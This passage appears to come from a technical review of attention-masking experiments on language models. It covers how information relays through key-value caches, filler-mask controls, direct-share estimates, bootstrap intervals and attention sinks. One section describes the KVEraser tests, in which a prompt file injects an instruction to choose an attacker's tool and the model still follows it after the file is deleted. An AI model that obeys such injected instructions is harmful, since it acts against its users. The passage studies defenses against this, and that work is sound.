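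How far could such copying reach? With a window of $W$ tokens, one layer can move information forward by at most $W-1$ positions, and the next layer can move it again. After $L$ layers the limit is

$$R_L = L(W-1)$$

where $R_L$ is a distance in tokens. For a 32-layer model with a 512-token window, that is 16,352 tokens. DeLise and Cromelin stress that this describes possible dependence only. Mistral and Muse Glimmer both use sliding-window attention in their published designs, which might have trained them to pass information along, but the five models differ in size, training and numerical precision too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

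### Copies that a probe can detect

Accuracy on a question shows only the copies that the model can use to answer it. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also looked for copies with a probe. They trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block and then drop the block's keys and values from the cache. The model writes each summary while the block is still visible, so the summary's stored states can hold information from the block that its words leave out.

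The first experiment tested whether the extra content in a summary's states matters. After the model wrote each summary, the cache was discarded and the summary's states were recomputed from the prompt and the summaries alone. The summaries were written in the same way as before, and recomputing their states did not change their words. Accuracy of a Qwen3-8B model on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. This compares a read-time mask, which hides the source block only from the reasoning after the summary, with an early mask, which also hides it from the summary's own states. The model had trained on summary states that carried traces of the block, so some of the 15-point loss may come from unfamiliar states rather than missing facts. The 66.1% figure also comes from 64 runs per problem, while the 50.8% figure comes from only 8.

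Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning text, then trained a small neural network as a probe to recover each digit from the keys and values of a summary. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data. Random guessing would be 10% accurate on each digit.

The first summary came before the passcode and gave chance accuracy, as causal attention requires. The second summary's tokens could attend to the passcode, and accuracy was 65.2% for Qwen3-8B and 71.2% for Qwen3-32B. The third summary's tokens could not attend to it, because the second block was already gone, but accuracy was still 26.7% and 23.0%. So some information about the digits passed from the second block to the third summary through states in between.

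The amount was small, since 26.7% accuracy per digit would recover only about one whole five-digit passcode in 700 if errors on the digits were independent. The passcode had nothing to do with the mathematics, so the model had no evident reason to carry it forward, and the result doesn't show that the model used it. In Qwen3-8B, the signal was almost absent at the fourth layer (10.8%) and reached 26.5% at the last. That fits the mechanism, since each step of copying takes at least one layer. A four-layer model that Kontonis and colleagues trained on synthetic data showed a similar level, 24.9%, which stayed constant during training while the model improved at its task. They concluded that the leak comes from the architecture and that models do not have to learn it.

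*Lost with a Map* (2026) studies conversations in which values such as a place or a time come up and may change. Linear probes recovered the exact values almost perfectly at the tokens that mention them, but much less often at the position where the model decides what to do next. At that position, a probe on Qwen-7B-IT recovered 29.5% of values, and 18.2% of those that differed from a default. The same probe at the first layer's input recovered about 2%, so the decision position did hold some information from the conversation. Values that name a category were easier to recover at the decision position than places, times and numbers.

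When the researchers added the name of the item to be filled in and probed the position just before the value, recovery rose to 70.8% and 61.8%. The model appears to fetch most exact values only once the item is specified. It could fetch them from the original mention or from a copy at another token, and a probe at a single position can't distinguish the two. The researchers warn that low recovery at the decision point does not mean the values are absent elsewhere. The results are therefore compatible with the rolling-cache experiments, in which tokens between the code and the answer carried the information.

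### Copied facts and copied conclusions

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) reports that later positions often hold a conclusion the model has already drawn from the sentence, so the information passed onward need not repeat the sentence itself. Prefill is the pass in which a model processes its prompt before it starts to answer.

Li's main example is a customer-service prompt of about 958 tokens. One line gives the user's role as a verified administrator. Under one rule, the model must not issue refunds for a suspended user and must call an escalation tool instead. Thirty neutral rules, a list of tools and a refund request follow, and the model must name the next tool call.

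Li changed the role to "suspended" and measured how far different caches moved the decision, on a scale from 0 (the old decision) to 1 (the decision after processing the new prompt from scratch). On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only the keys and values of the role's two tokens gave −0.028, while recomputing everything after the role gave 1.0. On a similar task about cancelling an order, replacing only the changed field gave 0.005 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 for Mistral-7B.

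Li concludes that the field's own keys and values account for less than 1% of the decision. But this design puts a new version of the role at the source while leaving the old one in the later states. It shows that the later states outweigh the source when the two conflict. It doesn't show whether the role's own states could support the decision if the later copies were absent.

To find out what the later states contain, Li kept the role fixed and changed one word in the rule so that the same role called for the opposite action. Transplanting the states after that word from one run to the other reproduced the whole change in the decision, with scores of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models. Transplanting only the changed word's own states reproduced none of it. The later states therefore contained more than a copy of the role, which was the same in both runs.

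The later tokens might still have held a copy of the changed word, which the final token then combined with the role. The timing counts against this, because a probe could read the correct action from later tokens about a third of the way up the layers, while the answer at the final token settled only about three quarters of the way up. This suggests that the model works out the action early, although the probe result does not prove that the decision relies on that information.

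The conclusion was concentrated at certain tokens. In the Qwen and Llama models, the eight most influential later positions carried 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random ones carried at most 0.035. Many of the influential positions were punctuation at the end of the rule or words in the final instructions. The contrast was much weaker in Gemma and Mistral, with about 0.95 for the most influential positions and roughly 0.5 for random ones. Li also inserted the later states of the opposite conclusion into an otherwise consistent cache, and the models followed the inserted states even though the role was intact and still visible.

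Two of Li's results limit how far this applies to the running example. When the question asked for a value almost word for word, replacing the field's own states had a substantial effect, between 0.25 and 0.63. Asking for a secret code is that kind of question, so direct reading should matter more there than in the refund task. Also, when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, replacing the role's states alone had an effect of 1.00, compared with 0.00 when it answered at once. The reasoning tokens attended to the role again. A read-time mask that ends when the model starts generating would not prevent this.

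### Removing a passage after the model has read it

Relay is a practical problem for software that deletes outdated or malicious text from a cache. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to delete such text. One method, delete-and-shift, drops the passage's rows and moves the later keys up, as in Zhou and colleagues' compaction. Any copies of the passage's information in later rows remain in the cache.

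One of their tests is weaker evidence of relay than it first appears. A long text gives two "magic numbers" for the same key, and after the earlier one is removed, the model should report only the later one. Llama-3.1-8B did so every time when it recomputed everything after the deletion, but in at most 3% of cases with delete-and-shift. However, when Li and colleagues inspected the failures of delete-and-shift in the same test on Qwen3-8B, the most common error was giving the correct number together with extra numbers that matched neither of the two. In those answers, something in the altered cache made the model list too many numbers, but the erased one had not resurfaced. An accuracy score alone can't distinguish these two kinds of failure.

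The test with malicious instructions gives better evidence. A file in the prompt told Qwen3-8B to choose a particular wrong tool. After delete-and-shift, the model failed on 72 of 100 examples, and in 53 of those failures (73.6%) it chose the tool that the deleted file had named. In question answering with a misleading passage, 51.1% of the 329 failures relied on the deleted passage. In both tests, many wrong answers matched the deleted text, which extra or random errors would not explain.

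Li and colleagues also tried recomputing only 15% of the text after the deleted passage, and the result depended on which part they recomputed. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.9% with delete-and-shift alone, 86.5% when the recomputed stretch came straight after the deletion and 79.3% when it came just before the question. Two other sets showed the same pattern. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (2026) points to a likely reason: a recomputed state still attends to the outdated states around it, whereas a state transplanted from a correct run brings correct information with it. Tokens recomputed straight after the deletion have only clean text before them, but those recomputed near the question take up the old information again from the states in between.

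The same problem may explain why partial repairs were unreliable in Li's refund experiments. Recomputing the role and about four influential later tokens was enough for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B needed more than 64.

KVEraser does not change the later states. A trained component replaces the keys and values at the deleted passage's positions with new ones meant to make the model behave as though the passage had never been there. On the magic-number task, it matched full recomputation almost perfectly for texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the later states still contain whatever information they copied from the passage; the new entries compensate for it. Normal behaviour after an edit is therefore weak evidence that no trace remains. In the tool test, KVEraser failed on 14 of 100 examples, and in all 14 the model chose the attacker's tool.

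### Hybrid models and separately encoded blocks

The proof that an early mask closes every path does not cover hybrid models, whose recurrent layers update a running state at every token:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, h_t)$$

ER enters this state at its own position and can influence every later value of $s_t$. Such a layer has no attention score between a later token and ER, so a source mask has nothing to set to minus infinity. Even an early mask on every attention layer does not block this path, so $R$ no longer measures all the relay.

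In Zhou and colleagues' quantity task, described in a later section, the hybrid model Qwen3.8-27B lost none of its 60 answers under a source mask. But the mask left the model's recurrent states in place, so the answers may still have needed the record. The recurrent layers hold only a limited trace, however, since the same model fell to 14.1% on the Wikipedia questions.

To remove the source from a hybrid model, a researcher has to rerun the recurrent layers without it, because they store one combined state and no separate entry for each token. Li also had to rerun the recurrent layers when reusing stored text in the hybrid Falcon-H1, although the attention layers' keys and values could be moved to a new prompt.

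The opposite extreme is to encode each document in a memory separately and join the stored keys and values afterwards. No document's tokens have attended to any other document, so they can't hold a copy of its information. If the software deletes one document before the question arrives and leaves the remaining position numbers unchanged, the cache is identical to one for which the model never encoded that document. For the stored text, a read-time mask and an early mask therefore give the same result.

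In Li's experiments, splitting a user's stored facts into as many as 16 separately encoded blocks left Qwen3-4B's decisions unchanged when the facts were independent, because the model could combine them when it read the question. Other decisions needed two linked facts, where one line named the setting that governed a request and another gave that setting's value. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with a normal run on 76% of 80 such cases when both lines were in the same block, but agreement fell to 46% when they were in different blocks, because the second block's tokens had never attended to the line that gave them their meaning.

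## Filler masks and other matched controls

Accuracy may drop under a source mask because the model needed the hidden sentence, or because hiding any text of that length disrupts the model. A filler mask helps separate these explanations by hiding the same number of tokens from text that doesn't contain the needed information. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly with filler hidden and 27% with the source hidden, the general effect of hiding tokens probably explains little of the drop.

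This reasoning depends on how well the two masks match. Zhou and colleagues found a filler mask that did far more damage than the source mask it was meant to control for.

### What to match

The filler mask should keep the source mask's query positions, layers, heads and starting time, and change only which tokens are hidden. In the running example, "The secret code is: ER" is six tokens, so the control would hide six tokens about trees or roads from the same later tokens, in every layer and head.

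The location of an early mask also changes how many connections it removes. Suppose the text has 100 tokens, at positions 0 to 99, and the source occupies positions 10 to 15. Hiding the source from the 84 tokens that follow it removes 6 × 84 = 504 connections in each head. Hiding filler at positions 80 to 85 from the 14 tokens that follow it removes only 6 × 14 = 84 connections. Filler close to the source therefore gives a fairer comparison. A read-time mask avoids this mismatch because it affects only the tokens after the whole text.

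Two masks that hide the same number of tokens may redistribute different amounts of attention. In the worked example, hiding ER multiplied the other weights by 2.24. The fifth position had a weight of only 0.045, so hiding it would multiply the others by 1.05. A filler mask on tokens that receive little attention therefore barely tests whether the redistribution does harm.

Before masking, a researcher can measure how much attention several candidate filler passages receive and prefer those that receive more. Exactly matching the source's attention in all 1,152 heads of a model like Qwen3-8B is unrealistic. Filler that receives as much attention as the source may also be an attention sink, or may matter to the answer. Reporting how much attention each mask removed is safer than claiming a perfect match.

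Distance from the question matters because many models' attention scores depend on it, and because sliding-window layers cannot attend to distant text. Placing one filler passage before the source and another after it helps show whether location affects the result. If the source opens the prompt, neutral text has to be added before it to serve as the first filler.

The control sentence should match the source sentence in form, which is easy to overlook. "The secret code is: ER" contains a label, a colon and an unusual value, so "The badge colour is: teal" would be a closer match than a remark about trees, which has none of these. But the control sentence must not compete with the answer. Hiding "The old code is: QT" could make ER easier to select, which would raise the control score and exaggerate the apparent importance of the source.

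No single control passage can match the source in every respect, so a study needs several, ideally chosen before anyone sees the results. It should also report each one's score separately, because an average could combine two harmless masks with one that ruins the answers.

### Choosing the test items

Masking cannot reveal a loss on a question that the model already gets wrong. One of Zhou and colleagues' texts gives a machine part an inspection interval of 233 hours and then an "auxiliary inspection interval" of 807 hours. Qwen3-4B wrongly answered 807 hours when asked for the current inspection interval with everything visible. It gave the same answer under two source masks and two filler masks, so the item looks robust to masking even though its score was zero from the start.

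Test items should therefore be questions that the unmasked model answers correctly. This selection also keeps lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to 60% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, it will be right on 70% of them, and one in seven of those correct answers will be luck. Any small disturbance can turn a lucky answer into a wrong one, so even a harmless filler mask may lower the score slightly. A fair test compares the source mask with the filler mask on the same selected items, rather than with the 100% that selection guarantees. Another option is to select items with one wording of the question and test them with another.

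Studies that select a model's errors and test whether a mask corrects them also need filler masks, because some errors will change to correct answers under almost any disturbance.

### Blocking a value in a conversation

*Lost with a Map* includes a large source-masking experiment with three filler controls. It used conversations from MultiWOZ, in which users look for hotels, restaurants and other services. Each test case concerned a value, such as a place or a price range, that the user had given at least three turns earlier and the system had not repeated since. The researchers stopped every later token from attending to the value's tokens in all layers and heads, which amounts to an early mask. They then checked whether the model still selected the right value.

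The three controls each hid an equally long span. One came from the same user turn, one from an earlier user turn and one from a random place in the prompt. The researchers ran all of them on the same cases, 1,186 to 1,195 for each of eight models. Without a mask, accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 60.5%. The source mask reduced it to between 20.2% and 23.9%, while no control changed it by more than 0.7 points. The table shows four of the models.

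| Model | No mask | Source mask | Source mask minus same-turn control | Source mask minus other-turn control | Source mask minus random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3% | 20.2% | −26.9 points | −27.0 points | −27.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 22.5% | −34.3 points | −34.6 points | −34.3 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60.5% | 23.9% | −35.8 points | −36.5 points | −36.2 points |
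| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.2% | 23.2% | −33.8 points | −34.1 points | −33.8 points |

The controls agree closely, which is good evidence that the loss comes from hiding the value itself. The same-turn control is especially useful because it comes from almost the same place in the conversation as the value. The mask also left other internal signals nearly intact. Probes that predict which kinds of request are active gave the same output with and without the mask in at least 98% of cases.

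The test included values that the models selected incorrectly even without a mask. These made up roughly half the cases and had little room to get worse, so the average drop understates the effect on the cases that the models could answer.

The remaining 20% to 24% could come from guesses, which sometimes succeed when a request has only a few possible values, such as a price range, or from other text, such as a later repetition by the user. It does not show that information leaked from the hidden tokens, because an early mask prevents that.

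### When a control removes part of the task

A filler mask can hide another value from the same conversation. If the test concerns the price range of a hotel, the researcher could hide the part of town instead. Both are short values that the user stated in a similar way, but the part of town is still a valid part of the user's request, so hiding it removes task content. *Lost with a Map* tried this mask but did not treat it as a null control, meaning one that should have no effect of its own.

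The issue came up in a comparison of current and superseded values. For each model, the researchers built 214 pairs of conversations. Both members of a pair contained the same two values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, at the same positions. Only the final cue differed, so that $v_1$ was still current in one member and $v_2$ had replaced it in the other. They then hid $v_1$ and measured the change in the margin

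$$z(H) = \log P(v_1 \mid H) - \log P(v_2 \mid H)$$

where $H$ is the conversation. Averaged over the eight models, the margin fell by 14.66 when $v_1$ was current and by 6.31 when it was superseded. An outdated value thus still affected the model, but less strongly.

With a random span hidden instead, the difference between the two members stayed between −0.09 and +0.05. With the value of another slot (a field of the request, such as price range) hidden, it ranged from +0.13 to +10.11. Subtracting that larger difference as background disturbance would have removed a real effect of the task.

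They used the random span to correct a second measure, which records whether the model favours the value that is currently valid. Let $x$ be the fall in the proportion of such correct decisions when $v_1$ is hidden, and $y$ the fall when the random span is hidden. The subscripts show whether $v_1$ is current or superseded. The correction, known as a difference-in-differences, is

$$D = (x_{\text{cur}} - y_{\text{cur}}) - (x_{\text{sup}} - y_{\text{sup}})$$

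Each bracket subtracts the loss that an equally long random mask causes in the same type of conversation. As an invented example, suppose hiding $v_1$ causes a loss of 70 points when $v_1$ is current and 5 when it is superseded, while the random mask causes losses of 2 and 1 points. The corrected difference is (70 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 64 points. In the experiment, the corrected difference was positive for all eight models, ranging from 5.1 points for OLMo-2-7B to 86.0 for Qwen2.5-7B.

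Even with the random mask as a control, $D$ can be positive when the source has the same influence on the margin in both conversations. Hiding $v_1$ lowers its support in both, which harms the decision when $v_1$ is correct but can only help when $v_2$ is correct. The change in the margin is better evidence that an update weakens the source's influence, because it measures support for $v_1$ in the same way each time. However, support for $v_1$ can still fall further in the conversation where it starts higher.

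Another test covered real errors, in which a model used an outdated value after the user had changed it. Hiding the outdated value repaired 17 of 29 errors by Qwen2.5-7B and 47 of 121 by Llama-3.1-8B. A random mask repaired 3 of the Qwen errors and 8 of the Llama errors. The filler control shows that some repairs would have happened anyway, but far too few to explain the result.

They then applied the masks to decisions the models had made correctly. Hiding the outdated value made only 2 of Qwen's 692 correct decisions and 9 of Llama's 702 wrong, whereas hiding the current value made 624 and 592 wrong. All these masks hide text that the user wrote about the same slot, so it is hard to attribute the difference to sentence form or to the general disturbance of masking.

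### A filler mask that ruined the answers

The most serious failure of a filler control in Zhou and colleagues' experiments involved Llama-3.2-3B and a simple question. Each text contained an old and a new record about a machine part, a sentence such as "The inspection label on Envelope-TEST-000 is amber", and a neutral note. The note consisted of two sentences, repeated six times, about a square seal, a blank signature box, a gray cover and a closed folder. The model had to give the inspection label, or answer UNKNOWN if it could not determine the label. The 240 questions came from 120 groups of records, each with two versions of the new record.

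The filler mask hid 31 tokens at the start of the note, to match the length of the old machine record. Neither the note nor the old record contained the label.

| Text hidden after processing | Correct labels out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 146 |
| First 31 tokens of the note | 8 |
| 31 tokens in the middle of the note | 163 |
| 31 tokens at the end of the note | 149 |
| All 127 tokens of the note | 39 |
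| The old machine record | 199 |

Because the middle and end passages used slightly different wording, Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with two identical 31-token passages in the note, 84 positions apart, hiding one at a time. The model gave 8 correct answers with the earlier copy hidden and 146 with the later copy hidden. The difference is 57.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 65, so identical wording and length were not enough to make the two masks equivalent.

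A software error is an unlikely explanation. Zhou and colleagues repeated a sample of 12 groups with differently implemented masks and got the same answers each time. In the instrumented runs, the hidden tokens received no attention.

The model still had the label. Every wrong answer was UNKNOWN, and with the mask still on, the model gave all 240 correct answers when the question named the sentence containing the label. It did so again when, instead, the instruction that allowed UNKNOWN was removed. To see what had changed, Zhou and colleagues measured the margin between the first token of the correct label and the first token of UNKNOWN.

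| Prompt | Margin with no mask | Margin with the early filler mask | Correct with no mask | Correct with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.20 | −3.05 | 146 | 8 |
| Question names the sentence | +11.30 | +8.48 | 240 | 240 |
| UNKNOWN option removed | +13.02 | +11.53 | 240 | 240 |

The mask lowered the label's margin over UNKNOWN in all three cases, by 1.5 to 3.3 nats. With the original prompt, the model gave the two almost equal probability, so this shift changed most answers. With the other prompts, the label led by so much that the mask did not visibly change the answers.

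This explains why the answers changed but not why hiding the early passage shifted the margin. Replacing "gray" with "plain" or extending the mask to the end of the sentence made little difference. Keeping the first four tokens of the note visible raised the score only from 8 to 18. Replacing the repeated sentences with varied ones helped more, but masking still reduced the number of correct answers from 218 to 186. Zhou and colleagues do not claim a single mechanism. Even comparing identical copies leaves two possible explanations, because the copies differ both in position and in the text the model processed before them.

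The failure was also specific to this model and this question. Five other models gave 240 correct labels under every mask in the table. Llama-3.2-3B answered all 240 questions about the old machine record correctly even with the start of the note hidden. A control may be harmless for one question and harmful for another, so researchers need to test it with the question and answer options they use.

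The control's length mattered too. Zhou and colleagues also used a shorter mask that hid only the number in the old record, with a shorter control that started at the same place in the note. That control left the total at 146 correct labels, so testing it alone would have missed the damage from the longer control.

The example shows why the unmasked score must appear beside the filler score. The old machine record was irrelevant to the label, and hiding it raised accuracy from 146 to 199, a gain of 22 points. Measured against the early filler mask, the gain would appear to be 80 points, mostly because the control failed.

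### Blocking other connections in the same layers

A filler mask changes which tokens are hidden. A related control blocks a different type of connection in the same layers. Researchers who have masked only a few layers can use it to test whether any interference there would have had the same effect.

Khan and colleagues used such controls in their encoder Laya. Blocking each marker's attention to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 removed most of the model's tendency to follow misplaced names. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text being classified had no effect on this tendency. When the names were in their proper places, blocking attention to them left accuracy at 90.0%, compared with 90.3% without a mask, so the four layers could evidently lose some connections without failing altogether.

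Blocking attention to the option's description did make the model follow misplaced names more often, because descriptions compete with names. The result was clearest in two versions that Khan and colleagues had trained to rely less on names. These followed a misplaced name on 11.2% and 15.9% of questions, and blocking the descriptions raised both rates to between 56% and 58%. The versions could still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. A connection that carries competing task information is therefore not a neutral control, as was also the case for the other slot's value in the dialogue experiment.

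In the running example, a researcher could block the question's attention to ER in layers 14 to 17, then block its attention to equally many filler tokens in those layers. Another control would stop six filler tokens from attending to ER while the question still could. If the answer changed only when the question could not attend to ER, that would suggest the question's tokens get the information directly from ER. Khan and colleagues' results show how to design such controls but not what to expect from a chatbot, because Laya's tokens attend in both directions and the test questions were synthetic.

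### The never-shown baseline and the direct share

Researchers can use a filler mask to estimate how well the model would do if the mask removed nothing relevant. The never-shown baseline is an estimate of how well it would do if the information had never been in the text. To measure this baseline, a researcher can replace ER with a placeholder (Karim and colleagues used "apple") and process the prompt from the beginning. The model then can't form any trace of the code, but it can still use any hints in the remaining text.

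Deleting the whole text instead would give a different baseline. Zhou and colleagues tested models without any history to check whether they knew the answers from training. That test cannot measure how often a model would guess correctly from the names still visible when only one record is missing. Replacing ER with another of the candidate codes would steer the model towards a particular wrong answer and push the baseline below the guessing rate.

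The baseline also depends on the answer format. A model with no preference among four candidate codes should score about 25%. If it is allowed to answer UNKNOWN, it might do so almost every time and score close to zero. The baseline must therefore use the same format and the same selected questions as the masked runs.

With both reference points, a researcher can express the effect of a read-time mask as a direct share:

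$$\text{direct share} = \frac{A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, measured under the filler mask, under the source mask and in the never-shown baseline. The denominator is the accuracy gained from having the information in the text. The numerator is the part of that gain lost when the question tokens can no longer attend to the source.

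Consider an invented example. A model scores 92% with no mask, 90% with a filler mask, 27% with a read-time source mask and 25% when the code was never in the text. The direct share is

$$\frac{90 - 27}{90 - 25} = \frac{63}{65} \approx 97\%$$

Almost all the benefit depended on the model attending to the source after it had processed the text. If the source mask had left accuracy at 60%, the direct share would have been (90 − 60)/(90 − 25), or 46%.

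An early mask can account for the remaining 54% of the benefit. Suppose it lowers accuracy to 25%, the same as the never-shown baseline. Accuracy is then 60 − 25 = 35 points higher with the read-time mask than with the early mask, and those 35 points are the 54% of the 65-point benefit that survived through relay. If the early mask left accuracy well above 25%, the researcher would need to check for a fault in the mask or a difference between the never-shown text and the original.

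### Resampling by item

These percentages come from a limited number of questions, so each needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap estimates one by repeatedly resampling the questions with replacement and recalculating the result. Each time a question is drawn, its answers from every condition must be included together. A five-question example, also invented, shows the procedure, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

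| Question | Filler mask | Source mask | Never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The three accuracies are 80%, 20% and 20%, so the direct share is 100%. One random draw might contain questions 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives accuracies of 80%, 40% and 20% and a direct share of 67%. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from several thousand draws. The change from 100% to 67% suggests that five questions are far too few for a real study.

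Comparing answers question by question removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty. This matters most when checking that a filler mask does little harm. Suppose the model answers 184 of 200 questions correctly without a mask and 180 with filler hidden, because five correct answers become wrong and one wrong answer becomes correct. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points in a paired analysis, or about 2.9 points if the two scores are treated as if from separate sets of questions.

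Questions that share material should be resampled together. Zhou and colleagues' 240 label questions came from 120 groups of records, so they resampled the groups and kept both versions of each. *Lost with a Map* resampled whole conversations in its source-masking experiment because one conversation could contribute several values. Adding more filler passages doesn't create more independent questions, so all the filler results for a question should stay with it when it is resampled.

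The bootstrap fails when every result is the same. If a filler mask causes no errors in 60 independent questions, every resample also contains no errors, so the interval has zero width. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.87% at the one-sided 95% confidence level.

### When the direct share misleads

The direct share becomes unstable when the information barely helps the model. Suppose accuracy is 35% with the filler mask and 25% in the never-shown baseline. A source-mask score of 30% gives a direct share of 50%, while a score of 27% gives 80%. In a test of 200 questions, those two scores differ by only six answers. The difference in percentage points is more informative here than the ratio.

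The ratio can also look plausible when the filler mask itself does damage. Suppose the filler mask in the invented example had lowered accuracy from 92% to 40%. The direct share would be (40 − 27)/(40 − 25), or 87%, not far from the original 97%, even though hiding irrelevant text had ruined most of the answers. Reports should therefore give all four accuracies alongside the ratio.

The share can exceed 100%. If the source mask leaves accuracy at 15%, below the 25% baseline, the formula gives 115%. The mask may have damaged the model, or the remaining states may favour a wrong answer. A share above 100% cannot mean more than complete dependence on the source.

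A low direct share can also be misread. If the source mask leaves accuracy at 90%, the direct share is zero, but the model may still read the source directly when it is unmasked and may have a relayed copy that works equally well when it is hidden. The formula measures how much of the benefit the model cannot get another way, which may differ from how much it normally gets by reading the source directly.

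A share of 46% is an average across questions, so the model might need the source for some questions and rely entirely on relayed copies for others. If the questions that need the source all ask for exact codes and the rest ask for general conclusions, separate results for the two types would be more useful than one average.

Accuracy also misses changes that do not alter the chosen answer. In the inspection-label experiment, the same filler mask lowered the margin under all three prompts but changed the number of correct answers under only one. A researcher can instead calculate the direct share from the average margin in each condition. The two versions may give different results, because a large drop can leave every answer correct if the margins started out large, and a small drop can change many answers if they started out small.

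## Checking that the mask removed information and did not break the model

A filler mask estimates the harm from hiding any text of a given length. But the source sentence may contain something the filler lacks, such as an attention sink or a word the model needs to phrase its answer properly. Hiding the sentence can then cause errors even if the model could still identify the code.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson divide the harm from ablation (removing part of a model's computation) into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing happens when whatever replaces that information misleads the rest of the model. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or end up in a state that never occurred in training.

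To compare the effects of deletion and spoofing, Li and Janson gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and Mary hands over an apple, and the model completes the sentence with the recipient's name, "John". Li and Janson replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time with a constant. Any constant deletes everything the output carried about the sentence, so differences between constants must come from spoofing. They then searched for the constant that disturbed the model's predictions least. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the disturbance caused by setting the output to zero, so spoofing accounted for nearly nine tenths of the component's apparent importance under zeroing. Using the component's average output disturbed the predictions less than zeroing did, but about two thirds of that disturbance was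 still spoofing.

A source mask changes the mixture of values that a head passes on, even though it doesn't insert a constant. The later layers may have rarely or never received such a mixture.

### Hiding an attention sink

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to it. Many heads put most of it on the first few tokens. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, identify such sinks by averaging the attention that a token receives from its own position and all later ones:

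$$\alpha(k) = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{T} a_{tk}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, which are numbered from 1, and $a_{tk}$ is one head's attention weight from position $t$ to position $k$. The head has a sink at $k$ if $\alpha(k)$ exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses.

The average helps separate a sink from a token that matters to one question. Suppose ER is the sixth of 101 tokens. The last token gives it a weight of 0.55, and the other 95 positions that can attend to it give it 0.01 each. Its average is (0.55 + 0.95)/96, or about 0.016. A sink that receives 0.6 from every position averages 0.6.

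Masking a sink does harm because it increases the head's attention weights on the other tokens. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90, ER 0.02 and eight other tokens 0.01 each. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds very little to the hidden state. Masking the first token makes each remaining weight ten times as large, so ER gets 0.20 and the others 0.10 each. The head now attends more strongly to the code, but the answer may get worse because the head's contribution to the hidden state is also ten times as large as usual. When many heads share the same sink, this happens in all of them at once.

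Salvatore and colleagues trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items, then disrupted their attention sinks. In one task the models repeated the whole list in any order, and in another they repeated only the last one to seven items. The disruption impaired recall of the whole list and removed the models' advantage on its early items, but did not affect recall of the last few. A check that covers only recent text could therefore miss the damage. Models trained only on word lists may depend on sinks differently from a chatbot, so which abilities were impaired is more informative here than how much.

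In the running example, the source comes first in the prompt, so it may include an attention sink. Two extra masks can separate the effect of losing the sink from the effect of losing the code. One hides only the token with the high average attention, and the other hides the rest of the source. If hiding the sink alone ruins the answers, masking the full source gives little evidence about the code.

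### Filler replacement and zeroing

In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of removing a prompt's content from the same places in the cache. After the model processed the prompt normally, they replaced the whole prompt's keys and values from a chosen layer upward, kept the originals in the lower layers, and let the model write its answer.

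The zeroing condition replaced each masked key and value with a vector of zeros. The filler condition replaced them with keys and values from a prompt of the same length and with the same chat template (the markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends), but with the letter "a" repeated in place of the user's text. Neither replacement contained information about the task.

Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, solved 90 of 100 school arithmetic problems with its cache intact. The table gives its accuracy when the replacement happened at the start of the answer.

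| Layers replaced | Filler | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 33 and above | About 90% | About 90% |
| 30 and above | 88% | 48% |
| 27 and above | Not stated as a number | 1% |

Replacing the keys and values in layers 30 to 35 with zeros lowered the score by 42 points, while replacing them with filler lowered it by 2. Both removed the arithmetic problem from those layers, so losing the problem can't explain the other 40 points. The model had already extracted the necessary information from the prompt in lower layers, or could still read it there while generating its output.

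Timing made a similar difference. When the model wrote 25 tokens before the replacement from layer 27, filler gave 87%. Zeroing reached that level only after about 170 tokens. The median normal answer was 147 tokens long, so most answers would already have been complete by then, and much of this recovery may be because the zeroing came too late to matter.

The gap had the same direction in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, and on two sets of Python programming problems, though it was smaller in Qwen3-8B. Both methods failed when the replacement extended down to the early layers at the start of the answer, where the model did need the prompt's content.

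Zeroing does harm partly because a zeroed key has a score of 0, whose exponential is 1, so it still takes a share of the attention. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the model has written five, each with a score of 2. The five exponentials add up to about 37, so the zeroed prompt takes 100/137, or 73%, of the attention, and its zeroed values add nothing to the head's output. The output shrinks to about a quarter of what it would be under a mask, which would divide all the attention among the five written tokens. Since masking gives the remaining values more weight, the collapse under zeroing does not predict how much harm a mask will do.

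Besides ordinary-looking numbers, the filler condition also preserved the chat template and probably a usable attention sink at the start. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these elements mattered. The 40 points could therefore reflect lost structural information, damage from unfamiliar vectors, or both.

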